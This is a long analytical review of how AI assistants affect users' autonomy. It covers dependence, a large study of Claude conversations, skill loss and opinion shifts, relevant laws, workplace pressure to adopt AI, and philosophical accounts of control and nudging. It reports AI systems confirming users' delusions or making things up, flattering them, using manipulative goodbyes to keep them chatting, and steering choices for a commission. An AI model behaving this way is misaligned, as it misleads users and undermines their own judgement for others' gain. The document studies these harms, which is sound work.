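In the trial, long daily use was associated with a larger increase in emotional dependence among people assigned impersonal topics, such as the history of technology, than among those who chose their own topics. So people who use a chatbot as an ordinary assistant, rather than as a friend, may also become dependent on it.

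### What happens in real conversations

The experiments cannot show how often any of this happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Because transcripts rarely reveal a user's values, the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user.

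Severe potential was rare. The most common type, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made things up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

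In many of the worrying cases, users asked for what Claude gave them. They wanted to know whether a partner was manipulative or what to text back, and Claude offered a verdict or wrote a full script, sometimes saying how many hours to wait before sending it. This looks more like a trade than a nudge, since the user gets the text message she wanted and the company gets a satisfied customer. The trade can still be bad for her if she regrets it later, and some users who had sent such messages came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

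The researchers found signs of actual harm in fewer conversations. In 0.018%, people had acted against their own values, and in 0.048% they had adopted false beliefs. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude. But the figures for potential harm may overstate the problem. If Claude called a partner abusive, that counted towards distorting the user's values, though some of these partners presumably were abusive. The researchers also checked the classifier rather leniently. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

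Sharma and colleagues also studied over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than average, and also of those in which they had come to believe something false. Approval was well below average only where people had acted on Claude's advice or judgements in ways that went against their values, often with signs of regret. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and so a company that trains its assistant on such ratings may be rewarding the wrong behaviour. The proportion of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose during 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed or different people had started rating it.

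### Lost skills and borrowed opinions

An assistant can also affect what its user is able to do. In an experiment that Buijsman and colleagues describe, students reviewed each other's work with prompts from an AI. When the researchers took the prompts away, the students wrote shorter and more generic comments. This shows that they had relied on the prompts, but not that they had lost a skill, since they may never have had it. The evidence that users lose skills is weaker. In another study, financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided, but people are not always good judges of their own skills.

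Assistants can also change their users' opinions. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a writing assistant that researchers had biased one way or the other. The participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's view, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it did not. In another experiment, people classified medical images with the help of a biased AI and kept making its mistakes in a second task without it.

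This is the best evidence here for steering that people do not notice. But it covers only single sessions, and an opinion about social media is much less fundamental than a person's deepest values. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that small shifts like this could add up over years of use, but nobody has followed users long enough to find out.

### When is dependence a loss?

People depend on many tools without being worse off. Danaher (2018), in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, examines the writer Nicholas Carr's argument that relying on automation weakens our minds. Carr argues that a user who hands trivial tasks to an assistant so that she can think about important things will lose the ability to do that too if she stops exercising her mind. He cites an experiment in which people who had worked on a logic puzzle without on-screen hints later did better than people who had used them,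 and remembered the solution better eight months afterwards.

Danaher accepts that people get worse at tasks they hand over, but denies that this is always bad. He was hopeless at budgeting, but his bank now sorts his spending automatically, so he no longer keeps track of it in his head and he saves more money. For people who are short of money or time, an assistant might free up mental capacity, because scarcity makes it harder to think. He argues that one should probably avoid an assistant if the task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to be widespread, and the practical benefits are slight.

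This rule is sensible but too permissive. It would allow an AI companion that slowly replaced a lonely person's friends if the companion brought her large benefits every evening. Danaher also argues that there is little point in keeping up a skill in case the technology fails, since total disconnection is rare. But a company can change or withdraw a single product at any time. When Replika removed erotic role play from its companion app, users reported reactions similar to grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues.

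Danaher is most sympathetic to the philosopher Evan Selinger's objection about personal messages. Selinger argues that an affectionate text is valuable partly because the sender was thinking of the other person when she wrote it, and that an assistant removes this value if it writes and sends the text for her. Danaher replies that the objection applies only to acts that are valuable mainly because a person does them consciously. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that such acts are common among the things people hand over, since personal relationships were the most frequent subject of conversations in which Claude took over someone's decisions or actions.

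Danaher uses Joseph Raz's theory that a person chooses autonomously if she understands her reasons, has enough good options, and is free from coercion and manipulation. An assistant can help with the options by narrowing thousands of films to a few she might like. Manipulation worries him more, but he notes that nobody's preferences are entirely of their own making, and that the medieval Church shaped people's choices more thoroughly than any app does. He thinks users can protect themselves by relying on their own judgement of whether an assistant makes them happy, because nobody is better placed to know.

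The later evidence supports this only in part. People got angry at a chatbot that pretended to grab their arm, so their own judgement gave them some protection in that case. But they preferred the flattering chatbot, and people who had come to believe false things gave Claude good ratings. A user may know best whether she is happy with an assistant, yet not be a good judge of whether it is misleading her.

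Buijsman and colleagues instead distinguish losing a skill from losing control over one's values, which they consider worse. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may have lost nothing important if an assistant helps her produce better software. But if her values change, she should at least be able to notice and decide whether the change fits the person she takes herself to be. A lost skill is also easier to detect than a change in values, and she can often relearn it. She will judge a change in her values by the new ones, and may see nothing wrong.

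This distinction explains why a calculator is harmless and a biased writing assistant may not be. It works less well for cases in between, because people use some skills to find out what they value. A person who has always asked an assistant what to say to her partner may not know what she wants to say. Sharma and colleagues therefore count a lost skill as disempowering if she needed it to perceive things accurately, to judge what matters to her or to act on it. The requirement that she be able to notice a change is also demanding. Children absorb most of their parents' values without noticing, and we usually still consider those values their own. A biased assistant seems worse mainly because somebody else may profit from the change.

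### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The main ban applies only if several conditions hold together:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- Someone therefore makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
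- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion app that keeps somebody talking for another 82 seconds meets the first three conditions more easily than the last. According to the Act's preamble, harm can accumulate over time, so a regulator might have a case if the app did this to the same person every night for months. Flattery is harder to bring under the ban because it can arise when a company trains its model on users' ratings, without anyone having chosen it as a technique, and it is unclear whether this makes it "purposefully manipulative". Dependence is harder still because it can grow without the system distorting any single decision.

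A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities that come from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. A lonely adult would have to argue that loneliness counts as a social situation under this ban.

The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. The Act defines a platform as a service that distributes its users' content to the public, so a private conversation with an assistant probably falls outside the rule. The older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive looks more useful. It bans practices that distort consumers' decisions about products. Under the European Commission's 2021 guidance, those decisions include whether to keep using a service, which is the decision a manipulative farewell is meant to affect.

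American states have passed laws specifically on companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell people in certain circumstances that they are not talking to a human. New York requires this reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. California requires it every three hours for users the company knows to be minors, with a suggestion to take a break. California also lets people sue if a violation injures them. An early version of its bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed that provision.

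These laws may well help people in a crisis, but they do little about steering. The apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested produced manipulative farewells after four exchanges, and the heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged 28 minutes a day. A reminder after three hours would have reached no one in either study. Telling someone that she is talking to a machine also helps little if she already knows this and still feels it would be rude to leave.

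### Designing for the user's own judgement

Koralus would like assistants to ask questions, as Socrates did, that help people examine their own views instead of guiding them towards an answer. Buijsman and colleagues suggest adding "positive friction", such as a pause or a prompt that makes users reflect before they accept a suggestion. Both ideas are plausible, but neither paper tests its idea on users of assistants, and Buijsman and colleagues say that more evidence is needed. Questions can also steer people. An assistant that asks "Have you thought about how he felt?" directs the user's attention, just as one that says "You were right" does.

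There is better evidence for changing the division of work. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI examined the scans independently, and the clinic called a woman back if either saw a problem. This arrangement detected cancer better than the usual two radiologists, and the radiologist still practised reading scans without help. Buijsman and colleagues recommend similar arrangements elsewhere. A private user could likewise draft a difficult message herself before looking at the assistant's version, although this takes away much of the convenience.

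They also propose assistants that adapt to each user's values, so that people from cultures whose values are poorly represented in the models do not gradually adopt someone else's. This could easily turn into flattery. An assistant that adapted to a user's belief that she is never at fault would protect her from outside influence but make her quarrels worse.

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding the behaviour. Cheng and colleagues showed that an unflattering chatbot can leave people more willing to repair a quarrel, though its ratings were slightly lower. Companies often train an assistant with a preference model, a second AI that scores its answers roughly as human raters would. To study how such training affects the behaviour, Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering answers. They then sampled 32 answers to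 each and used a standard preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest, even though better ones were often available.

A company could train a preference model to avoid such answers, but it would have to decide what counts as one. Sharma and colleagues counted a direct answer to a moral question as disempowering, but accepted a refusal or a question in return. Many people who ask whether they treated a friend badly want an honest opinion, and would reasonably find a question evasive. The researchers themselves say that safety should come first when someone is in immediate danger.

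A company could also ask for ratings later. A user who approves of a script for a text message has not yet seen her partner's reply. The company could ask her a week after she sent it whether she was glad she had, and train the assistant on her answer. This would reward the assistant for helping her write messages that she would still be glad she had sent. It would not protect someone who still believed something false, or whose values had changed without her noticing, because she would be just as satisfied a week later.

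## Are people pressured into using assistants, and can they refuse?

Other people can make an assistant hard to refuse even if the assistant never nudges or flatters anyone. Kuilman and colleagues imagine someone who enjoys washing her clothes by hand. When washing machines arrive, she loses nothing as long as she still has time to wash as she likes and nobody penalises her for it. But they call the invention a diminishment for her if everyone around her comes to expect her to have the hours a machine saves free, because she may then give up hand-washing for practical reasons while still preferring it.

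They think the same could happen with AI assistants. If assistants make their users more capable, people who reject them end up at a disadvantage and may have to adopt one to keep up with the "digitally savvy Joneses". Kuilman and colleagues think one person's loss should count, though they do not think it is enough reason to stop a technology.

This kind of adoption pressure can arise through competition, through the loss of alternatives, or through orders from an employer or a school.

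### Keeping up with everyone else

Competition needs nobody to intend any pressure:

1. Some people adopt an assistant because it helps them.
2. Their work becomes faster or more polished, and the teacher, manager or client who compares people starts to expect more.
3. People without an assistant fall behind, although their own work is as good as before.
4. Some of them adopt one to catch up, which raises the standard again for the rest.

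Suppose that the employees of a firm compete for promotion, and that they enjoy writing their own reports and learn from it. As an illustration, these invented scores show how well off one employee is:

| Colleagues who use an assistant | She writes her own reports | She uses an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 11 |
| Half | 6 | 8 |
| All | 2 | 5 |

This is a many-player version of the prisoner's dilemma between users with greedy negotiating assistants. The workers all adopt the assistant and get 5 points each, instead of the 10 each would get if nobody adopted it. Each worker's gain from adopting also grows from 1 point to 3 as her colleagues adopt.

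Suppose she likes writing so much that doing it herself is worth another 1.5 points. At first she refuses the assistant, because she scores 11.5 without it and 11 with it. Once half her colleagues use one, she scores 7.5 without it and 8 with it, so she gives in. She is in the same position as the person who washed her clothes by hand.

The table is based on the assumption that most of the benefit is an advantage over other people. If the assistant saved everyone an hour a day to spend as they liked, the bottom right score might be 13 and nobody would be trapped. So whether people are trapped depends on what they use the assistant for.

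Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, tested whether parents of teenagers value AI more for their child when more other teenagers use it. In their main experiment, they asked 993 American parents how much they would value a three-month AI subscription for their child, worth $60, if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One parent in a hundred then received either the subscription or money, depending on their answer, which gave all the parents a reason to answer honestly. The amount parents would pay rose by $1.83 for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers using AI, and by more than 60% in total as that share went from 20% to 80%.

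The researchers also told about half of the parents that, in an earlier experiment, students who had used AI without restrictions did nearly 20% worse on a later test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on their children's abilities, but would pay about as much for the subscription as the other parents. However, 57% of them would have preferred that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the parents who had not read the warning.

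One would expect this if parents were in the position of the employees in the table. Another explanation is that parents took other families' use as a sign that AI was good. But in follow-up experiments, telling parents that more teenagers used AI did not significantly change their opinion of its quality or their support for a ban.

Not all of these parents were trapped, since more than half of those who had not read the warning did not want a ban. Among parents who wanted a ban but let their own child use AI, only about 20% mentioned falling behind when the researchers asked why, though this was the most common kind of answer. The researchers also excluded half of the people who started the survey because they misunderstood how the payments worked. A parent's fear for a child may also be stronger than an adult's fear of falling behind at work.

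### Using a product one wishes did not exist

A similar experiment on social media measured more directly whether users would be happier without the product. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money it would take for them to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They asked about deactivating alone, deactivating when the researchers had asked the other participants at their university to do the same, and a deactivation that would cover all participants there. Some students had a chance that their choices would be carried out with real money.

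| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they wanted if others were asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants to leave, including themselves | $24 | $6 |

The last row suggests that the average user would rather be without these apps if everyone else were too, although the first row alone suggests that the apps make their users better off. Students who did not use the apps were willing to pay even more for the others to leave. Among users who wanted everyone to deactivate together, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 40% gave for TikTok and 76% for Instagram.

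The students disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. On the payment measure, 60% of TikTok users but only 46% of Instagram users would have been better off without the app. The order reversed when the researchers asked students whether they would prefer a world without it: 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. So it is uncertain which app traps a larger share of its users, and how large that share is.

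The analogy with assistants is also limited. People use Instagram largely because other people do, whereas an assistant can book a flight just as well if nobody else has one. Bursztyn and colleagues included a maps app for comparison, and only 5% of students wanted a world without it. An assistant that finds flights is probably more like the maps app, while one that polishes job applications is probably more like the subscription the parents wanted for their children.

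The two kinds of trap also differ in how people could get out. A student who uses Instagram only because her friends do has no reason to return once they have all left. In the invented firm, an employee whose colleagues had all given up their assistants could still gain a point by secretly using hers. An agreement not to use assistants competitively would therefore need ongoing enforcement.

### When the alternative disappears

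People can also lose the option of refusing an assistant when an organisation stops offering anything else. Imagine a housing office whose front desk costs €100,000 a year and serves 10,000 visitors, at €10 a visit. The office introduces an assistant, and nine out of ten visitors prefer it. The desk now costs €100 a visit, so the office closes it. The other 1,000 visitors have to use the assistant or go without help, although nobody intended to force them.

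Something like this may be starting to happen informally at work. A survey by SurveyMonkey and the broadcaster CNBC (SurveyMonkey, 2026) found that 23% of workers who use AI had told a colleague to ask AI before coming to them. They mostly wanted to save time or encourage colleagues to be more self-sufficient, but 12% said asking AI first was standard practice in their team. This is much less restrictive than closing a front desk, because a colleague can presumably still come back with a question the AI could not answer.

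Software companies can make an assistant harder to avoid by adding it to products that people already use. In 2025 Meta put a button for its assistant in WhatsApp that users could ignore but not remove. The button was a minor inconvenience, but Microsoft raised the price of Microsoft 365 subscriptions when it added its assistant, Copilot. In Australia, the annual price of a personal plan rose 45%. The country's consumer regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had led about 2.7 million customers to believe that they had to accept the new plan or cancel. Microsoft also offered a cheaper plan without Copilot, but according to the regulator, customers found out about it only if they began to cancel. Microsoft apologised the next month and offered refunds to those who switched to the cheaper plan.

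### Orders and scores at work

Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, gave employees a week to start using AI coding assistants and fired those who did not, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI*, reports. Other employers have made AI use a condition of getting ahead. Burleigh (2026), in *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI*, gives several examples:

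- The consultancy Accenture began to monitor some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools, and said it would consider only regular users for leadership positions.
- The accounting firm KPMG grades staff on how well they have met its goals for AI.
- Ring, a home security company owned by Amazon, requires everyone who applies for promotion to explain how they use AI.
- Meta assesses its employees' "AI-driven impact".

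These rules make little allowance for someone who does equally good work without AI. An employer that cared only about results could measure those and let people choose their tools.

Some technology companies ranked employees by their AI use, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The top user at Meta used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which Fortune (2026) estimated could have cost the company over $1.4 million. At Amazon, employees ran AI on trivial tasks to climb the rankings, according to a Financial Times report that Fortune (2026) summarised in May. 404 Media reports that Amazon later shut down its leaderboard because of the cheating. Meta, Microsoft and Uber also scrapped or scaled back theirs, according to LeadDev, a publication for software managers. Accenture has since asked employees to stop using AI for simple tasks such as emails because it costs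 too much, according to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals.

Employers soon dropped the crudest targets for AI use, apparently because of cost and cheating, not because workers had won a right to refuse. A company that stops counting tokens may still consider AI use in promotions.

These companies can give an exaggerated idea of workplace pressure. In SurveyMonkey's poll from the third quarter of 2026, only 6% of workers said their company required AI. Most said it had no official policy, and 37% never used AI at work. Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work (2026 Survey)* (2026), which surveyed 918 employed Americans online, reports similar figures. Only 4% said they had to use AI, and another 26% said their leaders strongly encouraged it without requiring it. Yet in response to a different question, 22% said they had official AI tools that they were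 expected to use. Many people evidently feel expected to use AI even when they are not formally required to.

There is less evidence that schools require AI use. Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed American school principals and found that AI use had spread faster than policies, teacher training or guidance for students. This suggests that students are more likely to feel pressure from their classmates' use of AI than from school rules.

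### Is there anything wrong with the pressure?

Many people are glad to use AI. Of the AI users SurveyMonkey polled, 68% said it had saved them time and 56% felt more confident in their skills. Omni Calculator asked workers how they felt when they were expected to use AI. Among those who were, about half chose a positive word such as "curious" or "relieved", and only about a fifth chose "anxious", "resentful" or "exhausted".

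Employers routinely choose their employees' tools. An accountant cannot insist on a paper ledger, and her clients would be worse off if she could. Pressure may even help people who would otherwise never learn that a tool is useful. Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, reports that supporters of token leaderboards see them as a necessary push, because many software developers distrust AI's output and resist using it regularly.

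This is a good argument for making people try an assistant, but a weaker one for making them keep using it. Someone who has tried it properly and still works better without it knows something about her job that her employer may not. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article on research co-written by Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford University. He and his co-authors found that mandates can raise productivity in the short term, but employees later tend to feel devalued and look for ways to comply mindlessly. He recommends encouraging people to experiment and share what works.

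People also refuse for reasons that productivity measures would miss. The most common reason workers gave Omni Calculator for avoiding or limiting AI was pride in doing the work themselves (39%), ahead of distrust of its accuracy (33%). Many wanted their messages to sound like them, and some wanted to keep their skills. Given a free choice, 22% would do their core work themselves even if it took longer. An employer does not have to pay for the extra hours, but it seems to have little reason to object if the work is good and on time.

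So ordinary pressure to use something useful is not wrong in itself. The objection to such pressure is stronger if the people who adopt an assistant would prefer that nobody did, as some of the parents and students would, or if someone who refuses loses access to something she needs, such as housing advice.

### What makes refusal possible

The simplest protection is an opt-out, but it works only if people know about it and can use it without losing too much. The customers in the Australian case allegedly did not know they could opt out. An opt-out also does little to protect people from competitive pressure. The employee in the invented firm was always free to write her own reports, but she lost the promotion because she refused to use the assistant.

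Many workers secretly opt out of using AI. In Omni Calculator's survey, 26% had avoided AI for a task without telling their manager or team, and 10% had claimed to use AI for work they had done themselves. About 40% of senior leaders had secretly avoided it, compared with about 20% of employees who manage no one. Senior leaders were also more likely to be expected to use AI, so they had more to avoid, but people may also find it easier to refuse secretly when fewer others check their work. A company can end secret refusal by monitoring log-ins.

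Legal rights to deal with a person offer firmer protection when an organisation wants to remove the human alternative. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have let consumers ask for human intervention before they sign a contract if the seller uses online tools such as chatbots. A Spanish law of December 2025 requires large companies to let customers speak to a person on request, and gave the companies a year to adapt. Such rights can be narrower than they sound. The general right to human intervention in EU data protection law covers significant automated decisions, so it would not keep the housing office's front desk open for someone who only wanted advice. It is too early to know how long people will have to wait to reach a person.

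Collective agreements can protect workers from being ordered to use AI. The contract that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike barred studios from requiring writers to use AI software, though writers could choose to use it if the company agreed. This comes close to a full right to refuse, which few workers have the bargaining power to win. More often, unions win a right to be consulted. Politico journalists had a contract that required notice and bargaining before certain uses of AI, and in November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the company had broken it by introducing two AI products. Such an agreement is enforceable and gives the union influence over how the company uses AI, but it doesn't give each journalist the right to avoid using it.

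In Germany, elected works councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees. But in January 2024, a Hamburg court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT, partly because staff used their own accounts and the employer could not see how they used them. By the same reasoning, a works council should have much more to bargain over when a system records each person's log-ins. Burleigh reports that Accenture exempted staff in 12 European countries from its promotion rule. She does not give the reason, but labour law of this kind is a plausible one.

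Each of these rights does little about competition unless it covers everyone who competes. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude from the parents' responses that information about risks will not be enough. They suggest that schools act collectively, for example by adopting structured AI tools that help students solve problems without giving them the answers. A complete ban would end the competitive pressure to use AI, but it would also take AI away from students who benefit from it. A school could instead let students use assistants for homework and base most of the grade on supervised work without them. Students who preferred to do their homework without an assistant would then be at much less of a disadvantage.

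## Does meaningful human control cover a user who is nudged or pressured?

Kuilman and colleagues ask whether meaningful human control can combat the social pressure to use an assistant or whether that pressure is outside its scope, and they leave the question open. Other parts of their paper could support either answer. They say that meaningful control requires technology to take people where they actually want to go, which an assistant doesn't do for someone who would rather not use it. But they also say that the concept requires only that someone be in control, who need not be the user.

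The answer depends partly on who is asking. A user may want to know whether somebody has wronged her by steering her or forcing an assistant on her. A person the assistant has harmed may want to know whether the user should answer for that harm. Theories of responsibility mainly address the second kind of question, and they have long had to account for people who act under threats, hypnosis or manipulation.

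### The argument for including them

Fischer and Ravizza designed guidance control to separate responsible people from those with an excuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that its requirement of reason-responsiveness excludes people who act because of potent drugs, brain damage, phobias, addiction or coercive threats. One example is an agoraphobic who could safely rescue someone in the street. He knows he ought to help, but his phobia makes it extremely hard to go out.

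The ownership requirement excludes people whose way of deciding is not their own, for example because of brainwashing or "strong nudging". Together, the two requirements suggest an argument for extending meaningful human control to users, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not make it themselves:

1. A user controls an assistant, in the sense that matters for responsibility, only if she has guidance control over what she does with it.
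2. Coercive threats can defeat reason-responsiveness, and manipulation or strong nudging can defeat ownership.
3. So a user who relies on an assistant because of a threat, manipulation or a strong nudge may lack control of it, even if it does everything she tells it to.

Veluwenkamp gives some support to the first step. On his definition, a particular person has meaningful human control if her control over the system makes her morally responsible. He adds that even without responsibility gaps, we would need the concept to make sure that the right person has this control. If a company steers its customers into handing over their affairs and then holds them responsible for the results, there is no responsibility gap, but the company may be holding the wrong people responsible.

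The second step is more doubtful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say how strong a nudge has to be to take away control, and philosophers disagree about whether threats and nudges take it away at all.

### An assistant that shapes the reasons it follows

When Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven moved from persons to systems, they replaced ownership with tracing. Tracing requires that some person understands the system and can expect to answer for it, but it sets no condition on where that person's own reasons came from. This gap matters little for a weapon, which does not usually change what its commander wants, but it matters more for a personal assistant, which may well change what its user wants.

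Suppose a travel assistant earns its maker a commission from one hotel chain. It always books what its user asks for, but it lists the chain's hotels first and describes them more warmly. Let W mean that she wants a room in the chain, and B that the assistant books one. If tracking means following her wishes, it requires:

- W □→ B: if she wanted the chain, it would book the chain.
- ¬W □→ ¬B: if she did not, it would not.

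The assistant meets both conditions, since it would have booked a guest house if she had asked for one. But her wish also depends on the assistant. Let C mean that the chain pays a commission. Without the commission, the assistant would have presented the options differently, and she would have wanted the guest house:

- ¬C □→ ¬W: if the chain paid no commission, she would not want the chain.

These invented figures for 100 travellers show how an ordinary test would miss the problem:

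| | No commission | Commission from the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers who want the chain | 30 | 70 |
| Travellers who want a guest house | 70 | 30 |
| Bookings that match the traveller's wish | 100 | 100 |

The assistant scores 100% in both columns, although the commission has changed what at least 40 people want. A tester could discover this only by varying the commission and seeing how travellers' wishes changed.

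One could repair the test by requiring that a user's wishes not depend on facts that give her no reason to have them. The maker's commission is such a fact, because it has no bearing on which room would suit her. The guest house's distance from her meeting is relevant, so an assistant could still change her mind by pointing it out. This requirement would restore part of what the theory lost when tracing replaced ownership.

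Another solution is to use Veluwenkamp's normative reasons, which are facts rather than states of mind. If the guest house is cheaper, quieter and closer, those facts are reasons to book it, whatever the traveller has come to want. An assistant that books the chain hotel does not respond to those reasons, so it fails the tracking condition.

This works if the nudge leads her to a clearly worse room. But if the chain happens to be better for her, the booking is correct and the normative test does not detect the steering. If neither is better, as in the hard choices Kozlovski describes, a nudge can decide which one she books without anyone making a mistake. Much commercial steering probably happens among options like these, because people are more likely to notice if they get a bad one.

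As in the casino case, a traveller's own choice is one of the normative reasons, so when the assistant gets her to want the chain, it also creates a reason to book it. We could avoid this problem by counting only choices she made without improper influence, but that returns us to the question of ownership.

Veluwenkamp notes that some philosophers think a person's reasons depend on the motivations she would have in ideal conditions, and that a system would then have to track those motivations. In ideal conditions, the traveller would presumably know about the commission, so this version handles the case better. But the maker would have to work out what she would want, and it earns more if it gets the answer wrong.

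### Do nudges take away control?

In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that the unthinking habits nudges rely on, such as accepting whatever option a form has already ticked, are often sensible ways of responding to reasons. A default is an implicit recommendation, and it is reasonable to give some weight to what other people recommend. Levy therefore rejects the view, which people often assume, that nudges bypass reasoning.

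Levy discusses an experiment in which 54% of lung specialists said they would order a CT scan for a patient. When other specialists read that a doctor had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers considered this a bias, because the patient's symptoms were the same in both cases. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about whether the patient needs a scan.

He accepts that nudges can undermine autonomy, but thinks they do so by giving people bad reasons, much as lies do. On this view, the traveller, unlike someone under hypnosis, reasonably took the order of the list as advice, but the advice was dishonest. She lacks information about how the assistant works, and the tracing condition already requires that kind of understanding. If we apply the condition to her, and not just to someone at the company, it can cover a hidden nudge without any addition.

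This explanation is less convincing for a companion chatbot that hints, as its user says goodbye, that it has one more thing to tell her. The hint makes her curious rather than recommending that she stay, and curiosity can keep her there even if she thinks she ought to go to bed. Levy himself allows that some influences may change behaviour without giving anyone a reason.

Other nudges may give a user more control. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy describes "nudges to reason", which change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence. An assistant that showed the full price of a room before the photographs might do this. So being nudged does not by itself mean that a user has lost control.

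Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, thinks even a helpful nudge takes something away. He acknowledges that Schmidt and Engelen (2020), in *The ethics of nudging*, surveyed several conceptions of autonomy and found it unclear that all nudges are a problem for any of them. His own explanation begins by separating sovereignty, or having the final say, from non-alienation, or living in line with one's deep commitments. A dieter who gives in to a dessert has the final say but acts against his commitments. If his son takes the dessert away, he keeps to his commitments but loses the final say.

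A nudged person can have both. Suppose a canteen puts salad at eye level, and a customer who wants to eat better picks it. She could have taken the chips, and her lunch suits her commitments. Enoch thinks she lacks the right connection between the two, since the canteen's arrangement does more than her own decision to explain why she eats as she thinks she should. He compares this with knowledge, which on some accounts also requires a connection between its parts. The tennis viewer's belief, for example, lacked that connection because it was true only by luck.

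Enoch may be right about autonomy, but this doesn't show that the customer lacks the control needed for responsibility. He says autonomy comes in degrees, and a small loss of it rarely excuses anyone. For example, the salad's position at eye level wouldn't excuse her if she stole it.

Parmer's (2023) account of nudging in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* probably best describes the travel assistant. A nudged person can reason well, because many of her rules of thumb are good and she can drop them if she sees a better way to reason. But a designer can then rely on her to guide herself towards the designer's own ends, as when the traveller's own thinking benefits the hotel chain.

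#### Manipulated agents

Philosophers have also argued about much stronger influences than nudges. Alfred Mele describes two professors, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Beth has other priorities until their dean, who wants her to publish more, secretly has brainwashers give her Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and for the same reasons, but Mele thinks she does not do so autonomously. If he is right, a theory of users' control has to take into account how users came to want what they want, as well as their present reasons.

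Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue against compatibilism in general. In his example, a man called Plum commits a murder for selfish reasons. In one version, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In others, they program him at the beginning of his life, or a strict community trains him to be selfish. In the last, ordinary causes determine what he does. Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility in every version. Pereboom thinks that Plum is not responsible when neuroscientists control him, and that no difference between the versions matters. He concludes that nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything.

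Reordering a list of hotels is a far weaker influence than brainwashing, so most nudged users have much more control than Beth or Plum. But Pereboom's argument shows a risk in extending the theory. Everybody's wishes have outside causes, including parents and advertising, so if an outside cause were enough to remove control, no user would ever have it.

Fischer and Ravizza's test is whether a person has taken responsibility for the way she decides. A user who knows that her assistant favours one hotel chain, but uses it anyway because it saves her time, passes this test. Like the person who tosses a coin, she can't blame the method afterwards. A user who doesn't know about the commission has a better excuse. But Beth could also come to take responsibility for her new values, so the test may be too easy to pass after thorough manipulation. Buijsman and colleagues' requirement that a person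 be able to notice a change in her values would help, since Beth can't judge a change that the dean has hidden from her.

### Do threats take away control?

Robert Nozick, whose theory of knowledge gave the tracking condition its name, also wrote the most influential modern account of coercion, in 1969. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that, on this account, a threat proposes to make someone worse off if she refuses, while an offer proposes to make her better off if she agrees. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer therefore depends on the baseline we compare it with. Nozick imagines an owner who beats his slave every morning and says that he will not do so tomorrow if the slave does what he asks. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so he counts it as a threat.

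Suppose a manager tells an employee to use an AI assistant or lose her job. This is a threat compared with last month, when she could do the work by hand, but if we compare it with what her employer owes her, it is a threat only if she is entitled to refuse. Some philosophers think coercion has to be wrongful. They would say a boss coerces an employee if he threatens to fire her unless she sleeps with him, but not if he threatens to fire her unless she does her job. So they would probably not consider an order to use an ordinary tool coercive. Others think legitimate threats can also coerce, as when a police officer tells someone to drop a gun. They could call the manager's order coercive without objecting to it.

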